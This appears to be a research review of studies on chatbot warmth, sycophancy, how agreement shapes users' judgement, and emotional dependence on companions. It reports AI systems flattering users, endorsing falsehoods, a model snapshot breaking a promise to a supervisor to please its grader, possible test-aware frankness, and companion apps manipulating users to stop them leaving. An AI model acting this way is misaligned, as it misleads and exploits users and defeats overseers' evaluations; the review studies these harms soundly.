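The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to make each reply warmer without changing its meaning or factual accuracy. The rewritten replies used more expressions of empathy, validating phrases, informal language and words like "we". The researchers then trained each of the five models to imitate these replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer than the originals.

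Both versions of each model answered questions from four tests: general trivia (TriviaQA), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and disinformation (Disinfo), and medicine (MedQA). The original models had error rates of 4% to 35% across the tests. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests.

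*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, from the University of Oxford, gives the example of a user asking whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. One original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. Its warm version invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history and said declassified US documents supported the idea of an escape.

The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. A user might mention feeling down, or add "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

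| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Nora's messages are close to the worst case, because she is upset and already has a view about who was wrong. Anger and happiness had no clear effect beyond the general effect of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues do not explain the smaller gap for deference, which is more surprising because one might expect a deferential user to get worse answers.

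The article's abstract gives a much larger increase in errors, of "10 to 30" points. The main text does not derive this range, and it doesn't match the overall average of 7.43. The average increase is about seven points for a plain question and eleven or twelve when the user expresses sadness or a false belief. No reported average comes close to thirty. The abstract's range probably describes some of the worse combinations of model, test and message, so the averages are a better guide to the typical effect of warmth in this experiment.

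Retraining can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers ran several checks on whether warmth itself caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, Llama-8b, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only slightly, to 6.99 points.

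The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. In every condition, the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones. Retraining alone therefore doesn't explain why the warm models became less accurate. Instructing the original models to be warm also made them less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

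It is unclear which part of "warmth" causes the harm. The warm examples were validating as well as friendly, and the cold ones were more direct as well as less emotional. A model that imitates validating phrases may well start validating false claims, even if a cheerful tone alone would have done no harm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that kindness and frankness often conflict in human writing, so a model that moves towards one moves away from the other. They leave open whether examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, would avoid the trade-off.

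The models are also fairly old, and large companies use more elaborate training. The results apply most directly to small developers who retrain an existing model to be a friend or counsellor. They still matter for anthropomorphic AI in general, because in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, warmth did more than any other trait to make a chatbot seem human.

### How sycophantic current models are

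Sycophancy rates in current models vary widely with the model and the test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a chatbot into agreeing when it shouldn't, and sent them to 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some much older ones. Depending on the model, between 0.18% and 47.88% of the messages led to inappropriate agreement. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models and reports that the share of topics on which they reversed their stance ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the small open model Mistral-7B. More capable models generally reversed their stance less often.

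The user's manner also matters. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages on average when the user seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

Information about the user also increases sycophancy. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had almost no effect. The users were fictional, and a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect. Still, the result suggests that a product's memory features can make a chatbot more sycophantic without further training.

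Models also respond to different kinds of pressure, as Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. After a model judged whether someone had acted wrongly, the user either stated the opposite opinion or mildly questioned the answer without giving an opinion. The researchers measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than when it was simply asked again. The table gives results for four of the models.

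| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

How easily a model gave in to one kind of pressure predicted almost nothing about how easily it gave in to the other. Among the ten models compared in detail, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did not give in to either, however uncertain its first answer had been. The others changed their verdicts far more on stories where their own answers varied from one attempt to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had only ten such stories, but a stated opinion changed its verdict on them 91.7 percentage points more often than asking again did. Family quarrels tend to be uncertain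 in this way, so an average over mostly clear-cut cases could understate how easily a chatbot would adopt Nora's view.

Huang and Zhang measured changes of verdict on the moral stories, but a change is not necessarily an error, because it may be a sensible response to a user's opinion on a hard question. They also tested the models on arithmetic problems with known answers, which made it possible to tell sensible changes from errors. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

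Every model still seems to favour the user's initial leaning when asked for help with a decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. All of them gave more considerations for that leaning than against it, and each, on average, agreed with users and flattered them. Newer models were no better or worse than older ones. OpenAI had reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues point out that it remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the benchmark of requests for advice.

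The best current models are now quite hard to talk out of a correct answer, but there is little sign of similar progress when users ask for advice. This would make sense if developers mostly test and train models on questions with checkable answers. A slight bias towards the user's view in each reply may also matter more than it seems to, because even brief agreement can distort a person's judgement.

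### Pleasing the user and pleasing the grader

Training rewards a chatbot for satisfying its grader, which is researchers' term for whatever produces the reward. The grader may be a reward model, an AI judge or a program that checks whether computer code works. If the reward comes from users' thumbs-up, satisfying the grader means pleasing the user, which is how people often describe sycophancy. With other graders, the response that earns the most reward may not be the one that pleases the user most.

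In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is influenced more by its grader or by its users. They used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, for example double rather than single quotation marks. In a second set, the preferences were reversed. If the model's style followed the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the grader had more influence on it than users did.

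Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, whether the tests set the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the researchers set users against the leadership, without a grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. So the model had not just become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

The same thing happened in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished work and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

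These results come from coding tasks and an unfinished model, so they don't show that ChatGPT flatters people to satisfy a grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might follow cues about user satisfaction in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only when a task resembles its training. Still, the distinction affects how much we can learn from a test. A model that responds to the user's wishes will flatter Nora whenever she seems to want it, and a good test should reveal that. But a model that responds to its grader may answer frankly when a conversation looks like a test of sycophancy, and its low sycophancy score would then be a poor guide to how it will answer Nora.

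## What agreement does to a person's judgement

Nora thought she was right about the car before she opened the chat, so a chatbot that agrees with her might change nothing. In experiments, people were surer of themselves and less willing to apologise when a chatbot agreed with them than when it told them they were wrong. It is much less clear whether talking to a chatbot that agrees leaves people worse off than talking to a friend or to nobody.

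### How often chatbots approve

The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The first set was 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. A language model then sorted the replies, human and artificial, by whether they explicitly endorsed what the writer had done or planned, explicitly declined to endorse it, or did neither. The main measure ignores the last group:

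endorsement rate = endorsements / (endorsements + rejections)

Humans affirmed users 39% of the time. The article's abstract reports that models did so "49% more often than humans", and its results section gives 48% for the advice requests. The gap is in percentage points. The article's chart measures each model's difference from the 39% human baseline, and the rates for individual models, listed in the earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), average about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The usual reading understates this difference by treating the gap as a relative increase, as in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, which describes a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user.

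However, the rate excludes replies that took neither side, which made up about 69% of the human answers and 57% to 86% of the models' answers, depending on the model. If we count every reply, using the numbers in the preprint, models endorsed the writer's conduct about 25% of the time and people 12%. Models rejected it only 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. The models' high rate therefore comes more from rejecting the conduct less often than from endorsing it more often.

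The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not in 51% of cases on average. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park after finding no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

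The set contained only writers whom readers had blamed, so the human rate is zero by construction, and a model that answered at random would score 50%. The models clearly often fail to tell people that they are in the wrong, but some of those failures may come from poor or different moral judgement rather than from a tendency to side with the user.

The third set was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having posted documents. The models endorsed 47% of these, again counting only replies that took a side. This set had no human answers for comparison.

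### Conviction and apology

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer. In one post, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering hosted by his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the writer had done.

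In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the opposite. Both versions had to stay polite and empathic. The approving version endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models did when given the same conversations.

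Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table gives the difference in average rating between people who received approval and people who received disapproval, with the percentage change in brackets.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
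|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. People probably hold firmer views about quarrels they have lived through. The half-point change in willingness to repair is modest, and intentions only roughly predict what people do. The closest measure of behaviour was a message participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

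According to the preprint, fewer than a tenth of the approving version's replies brought up how the other person might see things, which may be part of the explanation. If Nora's chatbot behaves the same way, she could talk about her sister for weeks without having to consider why her sister sold the car.

These experiments also tested whether praise has more effect when it seems to come from a mind. In the first, half of the replies sounded warm and human and half sounded neutral and machine-like. In the second, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply. Neither change had a detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted the supposed human more and rated the advice more highly. For this harm, a human-like manner seems to matter much less than which side the reply takes.

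### Why people go back

Participants rated the quality of the approving replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted the chatbot's competence and integrity 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Many described an approving chatbot as fair or objective. Approval also had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective.

In a commentary on the study, quoted in Neuroscience News' *How AI “Sycophancy” Warps Human Judgment*, the psychologist Anat Perry pointed out that developers have little commercial reason to reduce approval if it brings users back. But users seem to want only so much agreement. An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as the average commercial model with one that was much more so. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5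 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, although that last difference could easily be chance.

A third comparison helps to reconcile the two. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. People seem to want a chatbot that mostly takes their side, and today's products may already agree with them about as much as they want.

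### Certainty, politics and self-image

Agreement has similar effects on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People also thought the disagreeable chatbot was highly biased and the sycophantic one unbiased.

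The sycophantic chatbots also made participants more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This could matter in a quarrel, since someone who has just been assured that she is empathetic has less reason to wonder whether she has misread the other person.

Rathje and colleagues also found that a one-sided presentation of facts accounted for the change in people's attitudes, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. So the compliments may keep Nora coming back while the selection of facts changes her mind. These results come from chatbots that the researchers deliberately made sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the same work.

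### How fitted examples create false confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that agreement could mislead even someone who isn't vain and who weighs every piece of evidence correctly. In the paper's model, a sycophantic chatbot supplies examples that fit whatever the user already suspects.

Suppose Nora wonders whether people who sell a parent's property without asking the family are usually selfish or usually disorganised. She gives the first hypothesis a 60% probability and the second 40%. She then asks the chatbot for a real case. Selfishness is involved in 80% of real cases if the first hypothesis is true and in 20% if the second is.

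Now imagine many people in Nora's position.

1. Each tells the chatbot one hypothesis. They name the two in proportion to their beliefs, so 60% say "selfish" and 40% say "disorganised".
2. The chatbot ignores the real cases and picks one as if the stated hypothesis were true. Those who said "selfish" get a selfish case 80% of the time, and those who said "disorganised" get one 20% of the time. Overall, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of people get a selfish case.
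3. Everyone assumes that the case came from the real world and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. After a selfish case, belief in the first hypothesis rises to 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.56, or 86%. After a disorganised case, it falls to 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.44, or 27%.
4. The average belief in the first hypothesis is now 0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27%, which is 60%, exactly where it began.

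This is no accident of the numbers. Write P(h) for the current belief in a hypothesis h, P(d | h) for the probability of an example d if h is true, and P(d) for the overall probability of d given current beliefs. The average new belief in h is the sum, over all possible examples, of how often the chatbot supplies each one times the belief it produces:

Σ P(d) × [P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)] = P(h) × Σ P(d | h) = P(h)

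The first P(d) is how often the chatbot supplies the example. The second is how likely the user thought the example was before seeing it. Because the chatbot draws its examples from the user's beliefs, the two are equal and cancel. This leaves the sum of P(d | h) over all examples, which is 1.

An honest chatbot would supply examples as often as they really occur, so the terms would not cancel. After one honest case, average belief in the first hypothesis would rise to 74% if it were true and fall to 39% if it were false. With fitted examples, average belief stays at 60% either way, so the group learns nothing.

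Yet everyone in the group feels they have learned something. Those who saw a selfish case are now 86% sure of the first hypothesis, and the others are 73% sure of the second. Whatever the truth is, if each person sticks to one hypothesis and keeps asking, about 60% of them end up almost certain that such relatives are selfish and 40% almost certain that they are disorganised.

The argument depends on the user not knowing how the chatbot picks its examples. If Nora knew, she would learn nothing from a fitted case and stay at 60%. Average belief stays the same only if people name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If everyone instead named the more likely one, the result would be worse, because average belief in it would rise to 74% after one case whether or not it was true.

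### The number-rule experiment

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 people that a hidden rule governed sets of three numbers and showed them 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people naturally guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another set.

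The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. If someone had guessed "increases by two", 8-10-12 would fit the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it, though both obey the true rule. The default chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to give.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
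| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People given random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but even if all of its dropouts had failed, the group's success rate would still have been about a quarter.

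The planned comparisons gave weaker results. The most direct test of the theory compared examples chosen to fit the guess with examples chosen to contradict it, and the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not significant (p = 0.143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.043). Contradiction may have helped so little because a sequence like 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but not "increases by equal steps", while random even numbers rule out most wrong guesses.

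The confidence ratings suggest a milder effect than the article's description of sycophantic AI as "manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt". The default chatbot raised confidence by only five points out of a hundred, and most of the gap between the groups arose because random examples sharply reduced people's confidence in wrong guesses. In this game, the chatbot mainly left people confident in mistakes they had already made.

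A fifth group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that facts, not validation, changed political attitudes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that the share of arguments on the user's side predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A chatbot could therefore mislead Nora without complimenting her, by leaving out the two messages she ignored.

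### Compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin objects to the conclusion that sycophantic chatbots are harmful. He argues that a chatbot's effect, like a drug's, depends on what it is compared with. A drug can look good against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment. To know whether chatbots harm people, we have to compare them with what people would have done otherwise.

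He applies this to both halves of the work by Cheng and colleagues. Their human baseline consists of Reddit users and advice columnists, who have no friendship to protect, while most people take a quarrel to a spouse or friend, who may flatter them at least as much as a chatbot does. Their experiments compared an approving chatbot with one instructed to find the user's conduct unjustified, which is not how people normally get advice.

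The second point is more serious because we can't tell from a difference between two groups which one changed. Approval may have made people more stubborn, or condemnation may have made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral chatbot by having a second model strip validating language from its replies. In their study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that a good part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from their condemning chatbot, though it is not a failed replication, because the two studies asked slightly different questions.

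*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also includes a group with no chatbot. About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions from a pool of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and a fund. They stated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the user's leaning. If this sycophancy pushes people further the way they already lean, those with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart.

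People advised by a chatbot with ordinary levels of sycophancy ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between people who decided alone. They also answered questions with a correct solution slightly more accurately. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. The much more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction. Sycophancy did distort people's choices, but at ordinary levels it cancelled only part of the benefit of getting advice.

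What each chatbot supplied helps explain why this result differs from that of the number game. The ordinary chatbot still devoted 38% of its considerations to the other side, so it was far from supplying only examples that fitted the user's view. Users may also have expected some flattery and discounted it, which the derivation assumes they do not do. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did, which is consistent with experience teaching people to discount flattery.

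Nora's case is less favourable than the decisions in the experiment. The chatbot there had the full rules of every task, so it could provide real information as well as agreement, whereas Nora's chatbot has only her side of the story.

Tappin is right about what the evidence can support, but how much the objection matters depends on who is asking. A developer deciding how a chatbot should behave is choosing between versions of it, so comparing a more sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one is appropriate. Nora could have slept on it or talked to a frank aunt instead, so using the chatbot probably left her worse off. Someone whose only confidant is a friend who would also take their side might lose nothing. None of these experiments had people take their quarrel to a friend or relative instead, so they don't show which case is more common.

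### How long the effects last

Most of this evidence covers only a few minutes. The live chats about real conflicts lasted eight turns, and participants answered the questions straight afterwards. Nobody asked them a week later whether they had apologised. The number game took the typical person five and a half minutes.

The main exception is a three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

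The effects on judgement did not build up over the three weeks. People's certainty in their own views stayed flat or fell slightly, and it was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot also did not make people less intellectually humble or more likely to rate themselves above the average person. The study found weak evidence that they rated themselves more favourably against the people in their own lives, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.080).

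People who used the sycophantic chatbot may still have changed their behaviour, even if they became no more certain of being right. They reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice the other chatbots gave.

The trial also differed from Nora's situation because each conversation began with no record of the earlier ones, which probably reduced the effects. It therefore provides little evidence about a chatbot that remembers every previous complaint about the sister, or about the long conversations in which some users' beliefs grow increasingly detached from reality.

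## How people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot

Nora first took her quarrel to the chatbot because it answered late at night, when her aunt was asleep. Within three weeks, she depended on it. Researchers have pieced together how this happens from interviews, a few trials, and what users write when a chatbot they are attached to changes or disappears. They have not followed a large group of people through the whole process.

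### From convenience to need

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, asked 24 adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week to keep diaries for two weeks, and then interviewed them. All 24 gave convenience as a reason for using chatbots this way, and many mentioned that the chatbot answered quickly at any hour. Most also worried less about privacy and other people's reactions than when they confided in a person.

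People disclose a lot to chatbots with little encouragement. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with an AI model. Agreement averaged 68 out of 100, and making the model friendlier raised it by only about 2.5 points.

The more Nora discloses, the more specific the replies become and the more easily she feels understood. She also gets comfort quickly and reliably, which helps form a habit. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) argues that immediate closeness, low-risk disclosure and predictable affirmation keep people coming back, and may make them less willing to put effort into human relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to it every day. Some talked to it at lunch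 or before bed, and others kept it open while they worked.

People can have a habit without depending on it. Someone who reads the news every night, for example, may hardly notice missing a day. Nora's panic when the service went down shows that her chatbot use has become more than a habit.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in severe addictions people keep pursuing a drug or a bet that they enjoy less and less. Many people experience a milder version when they keep checking their phones without much pleasure.

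If this happens with chatbots, Nora should enjoy her chats less over the weeks but find it harder to miss one. Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to look for this pattern. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured wanting by asking people each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measure is imperfect because a person can be sad that something has ended without feeling any urge to resume it.

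### How the trial set the dose

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how relationship-seeking a model was, meaning how much it tried to build closeness by claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself and showing personal interest in the user. They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

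steered activations = original activations + λ × v

To find v, they collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. The number λ (lambda) sets how much of v is added or subtracted. At 0 the model behaves normally, at 1 it is very warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

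Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. In simulated conversations, a request to change style shifted models given written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with less than 0.25 points for strongly steered models.

The method that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial therefore can't show which of the two qualities made people attached.

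### What four weeks did

The trial's 2,028 participants talked to a steered version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses from −1 to 1, either personal topics or debates about UK policy, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

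The table compares people whose model had a positive dose with people whose model had a negative dose. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome over the month or at its end | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's chats end | +6.0 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
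| Seeing it as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The friendly versions' advantage in engagement over the cold versions shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. People tired of the friendly versions only slightly, rating them 0.17 points lower each session, or about three points out of a hundred over the month. This decline accounted for slightly less than half of the change. The rest came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

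Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster at higher doses, while people felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking. But the rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and it also occurred with the cold versions, so ordinary reluctance to see something end could explain part of it.

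Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23.0% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which they describe as a signal of dependency forming. But wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would show both by chance.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. There was one more for every 11 people who discussed personal topics with a friendly model instead of policy with a cold one.

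### Dose, memory and topic

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human.

They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model's behavior matched a dose of 0.28. Scores had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. If that trend has continued, ordinary chatbots may now be close to the dose at which people become most attached.

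Memory made little difference to participants' opinion of the model. They noticed it, rating the models with memory 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 for the others. But it had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, and it moved their view of the model only three points towards "friend". Even among models without memory, participants rated the friendly versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. A warm manner may give people much the same impression as being remembered.

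The topic of conversation mattered more for reliance than the model's manner. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and the gap widened over the month. Even if Nora's chatbot became less warm, she would still bring it her family troubles every night.

### The choice to say goodbye

Self-reports can mislead, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test at the end of their study. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness at the end of the week than those who finished at once (65.6 against 35.9).

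Kirk and colleagues found that the odds of people saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which would correspond to roughly 44% against 28% of people. They describe this as "twice as likely", which overstates the difference. People weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, so the longer exposure may not be the cause.

The goodbye test only partly supported the idea that friendliness causes attachment. Goodbyes were most common at moderate doses of relationship-seeking but also fairly common at the coldest setting, so goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. Some people probably said goodbye only to be polite.

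The evidence that relationship-seeking models increase interest in future companionship is more convincing. They did so after a month of conversations, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. The trial could not observe loss of control, because the researchers set the timetable and paid people to keep to it, so participants could not gradually increase their use of the model.

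### Feeling needed

Companion products can also create attachment by making users feel that the companion needs them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Laestadius and colleagues in which Replika users often felt compelled to attend to their companion's needs and emotions. The user gives care as well as receiving it. Users on Reddit have described guilt about "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting the account. One knew that his Replika was a program but still worried about what would happen to "her" if he could no longer talk to her.

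Some apps generate such appeals just as the user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a goodbye from a prepared list, 200 times for each app. In their abstract, they call these 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", but no human user wrote them.

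In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to delay the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. In some replies the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it acted out grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this, so such replies are avoidable. But the audit can't show that the other companies wanted them. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, for example, and a character in a romance may cling to the user because that is common in the genre.

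The researchers tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 US adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Inclination to stop using the app |
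|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The abstract's claim that manipulative replies increased engagement "by up to 14×" matches only the increase in the number of messages, which started close to zero. Time in the chat rose at most about sixfold, an increase of less than a minute and a half.

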